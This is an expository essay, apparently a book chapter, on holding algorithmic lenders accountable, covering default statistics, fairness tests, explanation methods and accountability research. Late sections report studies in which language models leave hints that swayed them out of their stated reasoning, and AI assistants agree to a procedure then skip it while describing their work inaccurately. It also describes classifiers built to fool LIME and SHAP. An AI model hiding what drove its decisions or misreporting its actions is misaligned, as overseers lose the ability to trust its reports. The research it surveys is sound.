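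But in a recession many borrowers lose their jobs at once, so defaults are not independent. Such a shared shock does not average out over 30,000 loans, as individual bad luck mostly does. If the recession raised everyone's risk from 4% to 4.33%, the expected number of defaults would be 1,300.

Even a tiny correlation matters. Suppose the correlation between any two loans is 0.001, on a scale where 0 means that the defaults are unrelated and 1 means that the two loans always default together. The standard deviation becomes:

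√(30,000 × 0.04 × 0.96 × (1 + 29,999 × 0.001)) ≈ 189

Now 1,300 defaults is only about half a standard deviation above the forecast, which is unremarkable.

The supervisor therefore has to ask whether the 4% was an average over good and bad years or a forecast for this particular year. If it was an average, one year with 1,300 defaults is little evidence of whether it was accurate. If it was a forecast for this year, the lender got it wrong, though perhaps forgivably. The supervisor can also check other lenders' results, because if their defaults were also about 8% above forecast, the economy is the more likely cause.

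As with approvals, errors can cancel in the total. Suppose the model predicts 600 defaults among 15,000 women and 600 among 15,000 men, and the actual counts are 450 and 750. The total matches the forecast of 1,200, but each group's count is more than six standard deviations from its own forecast. A recession would not normally lower one count and raise the other. So the supervisor should ask for the results by group and by level of predicted risk, as well as the total.

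### Comparing approvals

A supervisor can compare approval rates without waiting for anyone to repay. Suppose the lender approves 24,500 of 40,000 applicants from one group (61.25%) and 5,500 of 10,000 from another (55%).

The four-fifths rule is the 0.8 rule of thumb that researchers applied to New York's hiring audits. It comes from federal hiring guidelines, which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) has called an unconstitutional reading of employment law. Here the ratio is 55% divided by 61.25%, or 0.90, which is above 0.8, so the lender passes.

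A significance test gives a very different impression. The lender approves 60% of applicants overall. If both groups had the same underlying chance of approval, the gap between their rates would vary by luck alone, with a standard error of:

√(0.6 × 0.4 × (1/40,000 + 1/10,000)) ≈ 0.0055, or 0.55 percentage points

The actual gap of 6.25 points is about eleven standard errors. Luck is not a believable explanation.

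The two tests give different results because the four-fifths rule measures the size of the gap, while the significance test measures how likely a gap at least that large would be by chance alone. Even a small gap can be statistically significant when there are many applicants, and a large gap may be due to chance when there are few.

| First group approved | Second group approved | Ratio | Gap in standard errors |
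|---|---|---|---|
| 24,500 of 40,000 | 5,500 of 10,000 | 0.90 | 11 |
| 14 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0.71 | 1.3 |
| 39,200 of 40,000 | 9,200 of 10,000 | 0.94 | 30 |

The last row shows a weakness in the four-fifths rule. The lender approves 98% of one group and 92% of the other, so it passes easily, but it refuses people in the second group four times as often.

Neither test asks whether the lender had a good reason for the gap. Gail Heriot, in *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal*, argues that it is hard to think of a real job qualification without a disparate impact on some group. The same is probably true of income and credit history. A gap that luck cannot explain is a reason to investigate the lender, but does not show that it did anything wrong.

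Comparing default rates does not solve this. Coots and colleagues imagine a lender that estimates everyone's risk of default perfectly and lends to anyone whose risk is below 10%. If most borrowers in one group have a risk near 3% and most in another are near 8%, the second group will default more often, even though the lender held both groups to the same standard. They prefer to compare profits because interest rates should already reflect differences in risk. But comparing profits can also miss discrimination. If a lender refused some minority applicants at random and priced the remaining loans fairly, its profits would look the same for every group.

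Finding an error in the results may not show how to correct it. Coots and colleagues could remove the errors in their model by including race and sex, which US fair lending law forbids. They estimate that including them would raise approval rates by 1.5 percentage points for women and lower them by 3 points for Black applicants. Someone would still have to decide whether to ignore race and sex or to charge people with the same risk the same price.

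### What happens to the people a lender refuses

A medical trial follows both treated and untreated patients, but a lender can observe repayment only among the applicants it approved. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail decisions, where nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

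The group whose results are missing can be much larger than the group whose results are recorded. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 records from LendingClub, a US online lender, covering 53,367 completed loans and 337,277 rejected applications. Of the completed loans, 8,644 (16%) ended in default. Based on repayment records alone, the default rate for everyone who applied could have been anywhere from 2%, if none of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, to 89%, if all of them would have.

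Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, had unusually good evidence on how applicants whom lenders normally refuse would have repaid. Monedo, an online lender where several of the researchers had worked, approved 1,967 applications for small loans in Spain at random, including some it would normally have refused. Of the randomly approved borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those Monedo had accepted in the normal way.

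In the past, Monedo had accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants. If it would have accepted a similar share of the people in this comparison, the two figures imply that between 73% and 84% of those it would normally have refused would have fallen behind. Its model was therefore selecting better risks, but also turning away a sizeable minority who would have kept up their payments.

A lender that tests a model only on its past borrowers will overestimate the model's performance, because an earlier model has already removed most of the bad risks. In a simulation, Kozodoi and colleagues had a model choose the safest applicants from a pool. About 1% of those chosen were bad risks when the pool contained only people the lender had previously accepted, compared with 21% when it represented everyone who applied.

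Lenders can try to guess whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. The crudest method is to assume that all of them would have defaulted. When Kozodoi and colleagues trained a model on Monedo's data with this assumption, 31% of the borrowers it selected were bad risks, compared with 24% when they left refused applicants out. With the best method they tried, which added guessed outcomes for a few carefully chosen refused applicants, the figure was 22%.

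Guessing whether refused applicants would have defaulted helped more when the researchers used the guesses to test a model. They treated each applicant's existing score as a rough probability of default, used it to simulate possible outcomes many times and averaged the results. This reduced the typical error in predicting the share of bad loans from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3.

Missing outcomes affect only some tests of fairness. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that anyone can compare approval rates without knowing who would have repaid. But to check whether creditworthy people in both groups had the same chance of a loan, a supervisor needs the missing outcomes or a model that estimates them.

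### Approving some applicants at random

A lender can reduce the guesswork by doing what Monedo did. Suppose the hypothetical lender lends to 400 people picked at random from the 20,000 it would have refused, and 100 default. It can then estimate that 25% of the whole group would have defaulted, give or take about 4 percentage points. That means roughly 15,000 of the people it refuses in a year would have repaid, which it could not learn by counting defaults among its normal borrowers.

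That would let the supervisor and the public see how many reliable borrowers the policy excludes. It would not prove that the lender should have approved the excluded applicants, since a 25% default rate might make the loans unprofitable at any interest rate the law allows.

The experiment can hurt the people it includes. About 1,300 of Monedo's randomly approved borrowers fell at least three months behind, which can damage their credit records and lead to debt collection. A lender could limit the harm by making the loans small, or by choosing only applicants who narrowly missed the cutoff. The second option is also cheaper for the lender, but it reveals little about people further below the cutoff.

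### Late results and changing populations

Coots and colleagues published their study in December 2025, about six years after the platform made the loans. Some of that delay is unavoidable. If the hypothetical lender's loans last three years, it will have made another 90,000 loans before the last of the first year's 30,000 is due. Missed payments in the first few months give an earlier warning, though some borrowers get into trouble only later. In aviation, serious failures are too rare for this kind of counting to work.

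By the time results arrive, they may no longer describe current applicants because of drift, which takes two main forms. The applicants may change, for example because the lender starts advertising to students. Or the applicants may look the same while the link between their data and their repayments changes, as when a local employer closes and a steady job there no longer predicts repayment. The lender can spot the first kind within weeks by comparing all new applications, including those it refuses, with old ones, but it must wait for repayments to confirm the second.

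The model itself can cause drift. Suppose applicants learn that the lender prefers people with few credit cards, and many close accounts before applying. Their scores improve even though they are no more likely to repay. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies what happens when a population reacts to a model and the lender sees repayments only from the people it accepts. A lender that retrains its model only on those people will get a distorted picture of the new population. The paper examines how to use the application data of refused people, which the lender still has, to estimate the model's errors more accurately.

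Drift is a reason to keep monitoring a model's results after it has passed its first test. It also means that a good record last year is weaker evidence about this year's refusals.

### Measuring the wrong thing

The default rate mainly measures the lender's losses. It could stay at 4% while the lender refused thousands of applicants who would have repaid, and it counts a borrower who fell behind on rent to repay the loan as a success.

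A prediction can also be accurate but dangerous to act on. One program that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. This matched the hospital records, because doctors had sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment had kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the program to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. Figures on its accuracy would not have revealed the problem, but a doctor who could see how the program treated asthma might have noticed it.

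Defenders of judging by results can answer that the hospital should have tested the program on the decision it wanted to make, by comparing what happened to patients with and without the program's advice. That seems right, but someone has to realise that the prediction and the decision are different. Judging by results is also easier when both sides agree on what a good outcome is, as hospitals and patients usually do. Lenders and applicants often disagree, so a supervisor should not leave the choice of measure to the lender.

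### Why good figures do not answer one applicant

Suppose the applicant with a stranger's debt on file belongs to the group with the 55% approval rate. At the other group's rate, the lender would have approved 6,125 people from this group instead of 5,500, or 625 more. Even if discrimination caused the whole shortfall, the figures do not show which of the 4,500 refused applicants should have been among the 625. With no other evidence, the chance that this applicant was one of them is about 14%, while a claimant in an ordinary civil case usually has to show that their version is more likely than not. The figures also do not address the applicant's problem with the stranger's debt.

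Good figures would not disprove the complaint either. The lender could have exactly 1,200 defaults and identical approval rates for both groups, and still have refused 200 people because of errors in their files. Approving all 200 would raise its overall approval rate only from 60% to 60.4%, which someone watching the totals would probably not question.

Statistics about a group can still help one of its members get an explanation. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that in some US cases, including those about jury selection, employment and housing, statistical evidence that a process disproportionately excludes a race or sex is enough to make the decision-maker explain itself. If a court applied the same approach to the lender, the lender would have to justify its policy, and the applicant might get to see the file that lists the stranger's debt.

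## Whether explanations report what drove the decision

Suppose the lender has to explain why it rejected the application, and its letter cites only a missed payment. If the stranger's debt contributed as much to the rejection, the letter gives the applicant no reason to look for it. People who demand explanations usually assume that the lender can find out what drove its model's decision and will report it. Critics doubt that explanations are faithful in this sense.

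### How the explanations are computed

One of the most widely used post hoc methods relies on Shapley values, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The best-known software for it is SHAP.

Take a model that predicts an applicant's risk of default from two facts and refuses anyone above 12%.

| | No missed payment | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Low debts | 4% | 10% |
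| High debts | 6% | 24% |

The two facts interact. High debts add 2 percentage points to the risk of someone who has never missed a payment, but 14 points to the risk of someone who has. An applicant with both problems has a risk of 24%, which is 20 points above the 4% in the first cell. To divide the 20 points, the program adds the facts one at a time, in every possible order:

1. If debts come first, they add 2 points, and the missed payment then adds 18.
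2. If the missed payment comes first, it adds 6 points, and debts then add 14.

The Shapley value is the average for each fact. Debts get (2 + 14)/2 = 8 points and the missed payment gets (18 + 6)/2 = 12, which together make 20. For a model with *n* features, the value of feature *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *S* runs over every set of the other features, and *v*(*S*) is the prediction when the program has added only the features in *S*. Twenty features have more than a million combinations, so software usually estimates the values or uses shortcuts.

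The result can mislead an applicant who wants to know what to change. Taking the 8 points for debts off 24% leaves 16%, which would still mean refusal. But if the same person had low debts, the model would give them a risk of 10% and approve the loan.

LIME, another popular method, invents applicants who resemble the real one, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the results. It chooses the formula *g* that minimises

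Σ π(z) [ f(z) − g(z) ]²

plus a penalty for complexity, where *f* is the lender's model and π(*z*) gives more weight to invented applicants *z* who are closer to the real one. In the example, suppose LIME gives almost no weight to an invented applicant who differs in both respects. Its formula then assigns 14 points to debts and 18 to the missed payment. Those figures correctly predict what changing either fact would do, but for someone with neither problem the formula predicts an impossible risk of −8%.

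A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have altered the decision. In the example, the model would have approved the applicant if their recorded debts had been low or if they had not missed a payment, and either change alone would have been enough. A lender that reports only the missed payment is telling the truth, but it leaves out the debt entry, which belongs to a stranger.

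### How much room the lender has

The Shapley calculation above compared the applicant with people who had low debts and no missed payments. The lender could choose a different comparison group.

| Comparison group | Its risk | Points for debts | Points for missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low debts, no missed payment | 4% | 8 | 12 |
| High debts, no missed payment | 6% | 0 | 18 |
| Low debts, missed payment | 10% | 14 | 0 |

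Debts don't appear in the explanation if everyone in the comparison group has them too. Every row uses the same model, and the arithmetic in each is correct.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, found similar freedom in real data. They used four methods to explain one model's prediction for one person in an income dataset. SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the first of twelve features, while a counterfactual method gave the most weight to the ninth. In a standard credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person.

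The lender can also change the reasons by changing the model. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues trained two kinds of model that agreed on 94% of predictions, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each. With the credit data, they generated counterfactuals for a typical applicant who got the same decision from two models. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for the first model also worked for the second. In another test, SHAP's explanations of a tumour classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell from its explanations of a classifier trained on random labels.

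These demonstrations use small public datasets, so they do not show how often a real lender's letters mislead people. Disagreement between the methods also does not prove that any of them is wrong. In the two-fact example, SHAP and LIME give different numbers because they measure different things, and Bordt and colleagues argue that no fact about the model determines which to measure. A company debugging its own model can try several methods and keep whatever helps, but a bank that has refused someone who may sue has a reason to pick the explanation that is hardest to contest.

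A dishonest lender could also design a model to hide its discrimination from explanation methods. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built deliberately racist classifiers for which LIME and SHAP produced innocuous explanations. This worked because both methods test a model partly on invented applicants who look unlike any real applicant, and a model can treat invented applicants differently from real ones.

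Bordt and colleagues conclude that an outside examiner should ignore the lender's explanations. An examiner who can run applications through the model can test it directly for discrimination, and without that access the examiner cannot check the explanations. This is good advice for a supervisor, but the applicant whose credit file lists a stranger's debt still needs the lender's explanation to mention it.

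### The "bait and switch"

In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, the legal scholars Babic and Cohen (2023) object that methods like LIME are presented as giving the reasons for a decision, but the reasons come from a second model that approximates the one that made the decision. The original model would be unnecessary if the two always matched, and if they don't, some people will receive reasons that had nothing to do with their result.

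A hypothetical law school selects students with a neural network, using test scores and college grades, and explains rejections with a straight line that approximates the network. The line fits well for average applicants but badly for unusual ones. Someone with a test score of 175 would conclude from the line that a grade average of about 3.0 was enough, but the network requires at least 3.4. The school could draw a different line for each rejected applicant, but then two applicants who compared letters might find that each would have been admitted under the other's explanation.

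Babic and Cohen compare such a program to a clerk explaining to a prisoner why a judge refused parole. The clerk looks through the morning's cases, notices that everyone released had earned a high-school equivalency diploma, and tells the prisoner that parole was refused for lack of one. The clerk has found a pattern in the decisions but doesn't know the judge's reasons.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has argued that people are owed a justification, which need not be the actual cause of the decision. On this view, a bank may give any legitimate reason that fits the applicant's data. Babic and Cohen respond with the example of a judge who cites a lack of remorse when giving Black defendants long sentences, but never cites it with white defendants. Each long sentence has an acceptable justification, but racism still explains the pattern. The example seems decisive when the concern is discrimination.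 An applicant who wants to know what to change also needs the actual reason for the decision.

Their objection has less force against counterfactuals, which they do not focus on. If the lender removes the debt, reruns its own model and gets an approval, it has learned that the model that refused the applicant would have approved the same application without the debt. The lender may still have picked this counterfactual from a hundred, but it has not used a different model to explain the decision.

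### Using a model that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that organisations should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and instead use models that people can read, such as a short table of points or a small decision tree. The four-cell table above is another such model. An applicant who saw it would not need Shapley values, because it shows both ways to get approved.

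Babic and Cohen agree that readable models show the real reasons for a decision, but they would not require such models everywhere, because a simple rule stops being simple when it has thousands of inputs, and the most accurate models for some tasks are opaque. They tentatively support banning opaque models where democratic freedoms or fair procedure are at stake.

Rudin thinks people exaggerate how much accuracy readable models lose, particularly when the data comes in tables, as most credit data does. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition to explain an opaque model of home-equity borrowers. Her team submitted a readable model instead, and reported that it was about as accurate as the opaque ones.

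A newer comparison, *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (Cheng, Wang and Ghose, 2026), appears to contradict Rudin, but it did not test the carefully built kind of model she recommends. It tried several models on US mortgage applications from 2024. Logistic regression, a simple and fairly readable method, was 75.2% accurate, while the opaque XGBoost reached 87.5%. But the logistic regression was a weak model. Lenders had approved about 75% of the applications, so approving all of them would have been almost as accurate, and the model recognised 99.3% of the approvals but very few of the refusals. The models also predicted whether lenders would approve an application, not whether the borrower would repay.

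There is too little evidence to say that readable credit models are usually less accurate than other models, or that they never are. A lender can test this on its own loans by building both kinds of model and comparing their predictions with later repayments. If the readable model is about as accurate, the lender has little excuse for using the other.

### Language models that state their own reasons

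A language model can write out its reasoning before it decides, which might make LIME and SHAP unnecessary if that reasoning reports what drove the decision. Researchers test this by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. At a bank, the equivalent of the hint might be a broker's note in the file calling the applicant unreliable.

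Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, cites a 2025 study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young then tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 questions, in 41,832 runs. Their rates of mentioning such hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

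The rates also depend on how researchers score the reasoning. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. All of these models are older than the best ones a bank could rent in late 2026. Because the rates vary this much, a bank would have to test the model it uses.

A keyword search found that the models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that this gap depends on the kind of hint. The gap was 72.2% for hints that appealed to consistency and 38.7% for hints that invited the model to agree with someone, although some answers were cut short before they could mention a hint. An applicant normally sees only the final letter, so the bank should keep the model's reasoning as well.

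*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it does not mention the hint. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as a fabrication, since a model might be swayed by the broker's note and still rely on the debts it mentions. But if the note changed the decision, a letter that discusses only the debts omits what the applicant most needs to challenge.

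Models' accounts of their own actions can also be wrong. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) compares what AI assistants said about following a procedure with the log of their actions. It covers 2,031 sessions, mostly with six models that newer ones have since replaced, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. In the main test, the assistants were supposed to open 50 files one at a time. Under the default wording, none did in any of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions and then read the files in a batch.

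The zero is less serious than it sounds, because Shin gives the default wording only as "check these files". When the instructions explicitly prohibited batch reading, compliance ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4. Compliance also varied by task. The models recorded a rationale for each decision 97% of the time, but masked personal data before analysing it only 4% of the time. A single correction fixed the behaviour in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it under the default wording.

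Nine people saw only the assistants' text, and their majority vote identified none of the 15 sessions in which the assistant had followed the procedure. Shin also offers a proof that nobody could detect the gap from text alone, but the proof assumes that the text carries no information about the part of the behaviour in question, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Even without the proof, if a bank's AI agent reports that it checked every document, the bank should look at the log.

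### Training a model to explain credit decisions

To improve explanations, Cheng and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to reason about a mortgage application and write an explanation before deciding. The training rewarded correct decisions, and a later stage rewarded plain and polite letters to consumers. Three loan professionals preferred the trained model's explanations to the original model's in 24 of 30 comparisons, and consumers preferred them in 418 of 536.

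An explanation that people may prefer because it is clear or supports a better decision is not necessarily faithful. An explanation that comes before the decision could influence it, but Cheng and colleagues did not test whether changing the explanation would change the decision.

They also wanted the decision to stay the same whether the model was writing to a loan officer or to the applicant. The two versions have similar accuracy, at 84.5% and 82.5%, but the other reported results imply that the loan officer version approves about 74% of applications and the consumer version about 87%. The two must therefore disagree on at least 13 applications in 100. Some applicants could receive a letter explaining an approval while the loan officer receives reasons for refusing them.

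### People also invent reasons

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right more than three times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them gave the position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice. A loan officer who gives an applicant's debts as the reason for refusing a loan may be just as mistaken about what prompted the decision.

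John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics hold machines to a double standard by demanding a kind of transparency that human decision-makers cannot provide. Babic and Cohen accept that judges often do not know their own motives, and that it makes no sense to require the impossible of them. But they reply that people can get the real reasons for a decision from a readable model, and so may insist on them.

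That reply justifies asking more of a lender that could use a readable model, but it does not show that a human officer would be better than an opaque model. The opaque model has an advantage, because an examiner can remove one debt from an application and run it again with everything else unchanged. The examiner can't repeat a decision this way with a loan officer, who would remember the first version of the file. However, the model's errors spread further, since the same mistake can affect all 50,000 of the lender's applications.

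### A test for the lender's letters

Rerunning applications also offers a way to test explanations. The lender would first fix its model and its letters, and an outside examiner would then choose a random sample of refusals. For each one, the examiner would:

1. Change the factors the letter names, and check that the decision changes as the letter implies.
2. Restore them, change the factors the letter leaves out, and check that the refusal stands.
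3. Repeat both steps many times if the model's answers vary from run to run.

In the two-fact example, a letter that cites only the missed payment passes the first step but fails the second, because lower debts would also have led to an approval. The examiner has to test combinations of changes too. If the cutoff were 5% instead of 12%, only both changes together would lead to an approval. The altered applications must also describe people who could exist, or the examiner will repeat the mistake that lets a rigged model pass.

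Applicants need the letters because they cannot run the model, though Bordt and colleagues might ask why an examiner who can do all this still needs them. Finding all of 299 letters sound would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% were faulty, by the same arithmetic an auditor would use for wrong refusals.

A faithful letter can still be useless if the applicant does not understand it. The lender could test this by giving each volunteer an invented credit history and a credit file with one debt that does not match it. Some volunteers would also get the refusal letter. If they found the wrong debt no more often than the others, the letter would have failed to help people find errors, which is the clearest reason for sending it. A legislature or supervisor would have to decide how many people must find the error, and should do so before anyone sees the results.

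## Whether answering for procedure or for results improves decisions

Refusal letters, logs and default figures let outsiders judge a lender after it has acted, and they may also change how its staff work beforehand. An analyst who expects questions about the cutoff may choose it more carefully, or may just choose one that is easy to defend. A bonus that depends on the default rate may lead the analyst to look for better data, or just to hope for a good year.

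Psychologists distinguish process accountability, in which people expect to justify how they reached a decision, from outcome accountability, in which they answer only for how it turned out. For years most experiments favoured process accountability, but some of that evidence has proved weak, and a much longer experiment favoured outcome accountability.

### When answering to someone helps at all

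In a 1999 review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability makes people think harder and more self-critically only under fairly narrow conditions. Before forming an opinion, people must learn that they will have to justify it, and they must not know what their audience thinks. The audience should care about accuracy, ask about the process, be reasonably well informed and have a legitimate reason for asking.

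*Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* describes an experiment in which people who knew their audience's views tended to move towards them, while those who had already committed themselves put their effort into defending what they had said. A bank's model reviewer who knows that the head of lending wants a model approved is likely to lean towards approving it. A reviewer who is first questioned a year after the approval is likely to defend it.

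### The experiments that favoured procedure

*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) tested ways to stop people from putting more money into failing projects. In experiments of this kind, participants choose a project to fund, learn that it is doing badly, and decide how much more to give it. People who had to answer for how they decided put less into the failing project, while those who had to answer for the result tended to put in more. This makes sense if people keep funding a project in the hope of proving that they were right to choose it.

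The finding may not be reliable. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study (Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2021) and marks it as failed. The team found no effect when they kept closely to the original materials, or when they tried again with more people and a stronger form of accountability. Schulz-Hardt and Rollwage (2023), in *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?*, report two further experiments in which neither kind of accountability changed how strongly people avoided losses.

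In a 1996 study, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates asked people to judge other people's attitudes and say how sure they were. Holding people accountable for their procedure did not make their judgements more accurate overall. In one experiment it improved calibration, so that, for example, answers people gave a 70% chance of being right were right closer to 70% of the time. In the other it made people better at giving higher probabilities to right answers than to wrong ones. They also used more of the information available, including some that was irrelevant. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared holding people accountable for results to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, because it adds pressure without advice.

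De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga found that the benefit of process accountability depends on the task (*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, 2011). De Langhe's doctoral thesis, *Contingencies*, gives the fullest account. Students predicted how popular various mobile phones would be with elderly customers, and learned the right answer after each guess. Half expected an interview about how they made their predictions, and the others expected a score for accuracy. All of them agreed to let other participants and instructors see their evaluations.

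In the simple version, each feature of the phone added a fixed amount to its popularity. If *C*₁, *C*₂ and *C*₃ are 1 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent, the rule in the first study was:

popularity = 1 + 3*C*₁ + 2*C*₂ + *C*₃ + a random error

Students who had to justify their method did better at this. In the first study, with 131 students across both versions of the task, the reported results imply that their typical error was about 0.2 points smaller on a scale from 0 to 8. In the second, with 87 students, their typical error was 2.46 points, compared with 2.73 for the other students, on a scale from 0 to 10. In the third, where all 86 students did the simple version, it was 1.38, compared with 1.71. Their error was therefore 10% to 20% smaller in each study.

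The harder version put the simple score through a curve, so each feature's effect depended on the others. Adding the third feature to a phone with neither of the other two raised its popularity from 1 to 4.3, but adding it to a phone with both lowered it from 4.3 to 1. The two groups did about equally well on this version.

In the third study de Langhe also fitted two models to each student's predictions, one based on weighing each feature separately and the other on remembering similar phones. Process accountability made students weigh features more consistently but did not change their use of memory. The gain in consistency was mainly among students who did not already like to think analytically. Weighing features separately works only if each has the same effect regardless of the others. This is often untrue of credit risk, since high debts may matter far more for someone who has also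 missed a payment.

These studies had no group without accountability, so the difference could mean that answering for results makes decisions worse. Later experiments in Berlin and Basel included such a group. Participants estimated how poisonous invented bugs were from features such as leg length, and some had to explain 20 of their 250 training judgements well enough for a stranger to repeat them. The explanations made no difference to accuracy, either for 144 people on a task where the features interacted or for 110 on one where they added up. People who gave more informative explanations did no better than people who gave poor ones.

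That may be because 20 explanations were too few to change anyone's habits. Everyone also earned money for accurate answers, so even the comparison group was, in a sense, answering for results. But the experiments suggest that a bank should not expect its analysts' judgement to improve just because they have to write down their reasons.

### A forecasting tournament that favoured results

Tetlock also worked on a much longer experiment, part of a forecasting tournament funded by a research agency of the US intelligence services. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 volunteers estimated the chances of political and economic events, such as whether the World Health Organization would confirm a case of Ebola in an EU country before June. There were 137 questions, and volunteers could update their forecasts on each question until it closed.

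Everyone took the same 90-minute course, which taught them, for example, to start from how often similar events had happened before. The researchers then randomly assigned people to three groups. The first group answered only for accuracy. The second answered only for procedure. Half of each person's procedure score depended on how useful other forecasters found their written reasons, and half on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often. The third group answered for accuracy and procedure equally.

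The measure of accuracy was the Brier score. It takes the gap between the probability given to each possible answer and what happened (1 for the answer that came true, 0 for the others), squares the gaps and adds them up. Someone who gave 75% to the right answer of two would score:

(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125

A perfect forecast scores 0, and an even guess between two answers scores 0.5.

| What people answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | How often a written comment led a reader to change a forecast |
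|---|---|---|
| Results | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Procedure | 0.33 | 10.6% |

On questions with two possible answers, the gap between the top and bottom rows is roughly equivalent to always assigning the right answer a probability of 63% instead of 59%. The gap between individuals was smaller, about 0.02 points. It was absent on the early questions and appeared on later ones, so an afternoon-long experiment would probably have missed it. Individuals who were accountable for both procedure and results did about as well as those accountable for results alone.

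In all three groups, people who reported using the course's guidelines more forecast better. But the group with the strongest incentive to use them came last. Some of its members may have used the guidelines to earn points rather than to improve their forecasts.

Feedback may explain part of the difference. People who answered for results got accuracy scores about three times a month. Those who answered for procedure could see how each question turned out, but got a full breakdown of their accuracy only after the tournament. A separate set of forecasters, who were not held accountable for procedure or results, did worse than any of the three groups, with a score of 0.41. This comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers recruited those forecasters differently and did not train them.

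The last column of the table favours procedure. Readers were more likely to act on comments written by people who had to defend their reasoning. When readers changed a forecast after reading a comment, they usually improved it, whichever group the writer belonged to. At a bank, accountability for procedure could help whoever takes over a model after its builder leaves.

### Ritual and luck

*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes how both kinds of accountability can fail. When people are judged on procedure, following it can become a ritual. Employees stick to accepted practice and, when things go wrong, say they did everything expected of them. Suppose a lender requires six tests before anyone uses a model, all on last year's applicants, but has since started advertising to students. An analyst can run all six, file the results and approve a model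 that nobody has tested on students. New York's hiring audits had a similar weakness.

Judging people on results can reward luck. Ten lenders in different regions might each have 30,000 loans, an equally good model and 1,200 expected defaults. If regional economies make the count vary by about 189 in a typical year, the luckiest lender will have roughly 910 defaults and the unluckiest about 1,490. A board that compared the ten figures might promote one analyst and dismiss another who had done the same work.

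Boards have paid executives for luck. In 2001 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan showed that the pay of American oil executives rose with the world oil price, which the executives did not control. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rated the same medical decision as worse if the patient died.

Asking about procedure does not remove the influence of luck either. Markman and Tetlock compared investors who answered for their decision process with others who answered for performance. Those who answered for process reacted more strongly to near misses, putting less money into investments that had nearly failed and more into ones that had nearly succeeded. Perhaps a near miss feels like evidence about the quality of a decision, even if it happened by chance.

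Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, frame the problem as a choice between two errors, sticking too closely to the rules and straying too far from them. *What I do or how I do it* (2021), a study of managers, found that those who answered for process explored new options more, and those who answered for outcomes explored less. This contradicts a claim that defenders of outcome accountability often make, that it pushes people to find new methods. The effect may depend on how loosely the process is defined, because a manager who only has to explain a choice is free to try something new, unlike one who has to follow a checklist.

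### From students to regulated firms

These experiments are a limited guide to how accountability works in banks. Patil and colleagues note that in most of them, people who answered for procedure did not know which procedures their evaluators considered good, so they had to think broadly. A regulated bank usually does know, because its supervisor publishes guidance. It therefore does not meet one of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions, that the evaluator's views are unknown, and its staff may just give the supervisor what the guidance describes. A supervisor could restore some uncertainty by asking staff to defend decisions they did not expect to be asked about.

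In the experiments, people in the process groups also often expected an interview about their thinking, while those in the outcome groups might get only a score or a bonus. Patil and colleagues suspect that the interview made people feel respected, which could account for some of the benefit. A bank examination may not make people feel that way.

There is less evidence on professionals, but it is fairly encouraging. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (2022) involved 248 participants and six organisations. Professional regulators who had to answer for a judgement remembered the facts better and were less swayed by whatever they had read last. The study tested accountability in general, on a set task, so it does not show whether a regulator should answer for procedure or for results.

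Dunegan, a management researcher, tested two earlier recommendations for avoiding bad investments in a working organisation. Both had been based mainly on research with students. Dunegan found some support for giving the later decisions to someone other than the person who made the first one, but reducing the risk of project failure did not help.

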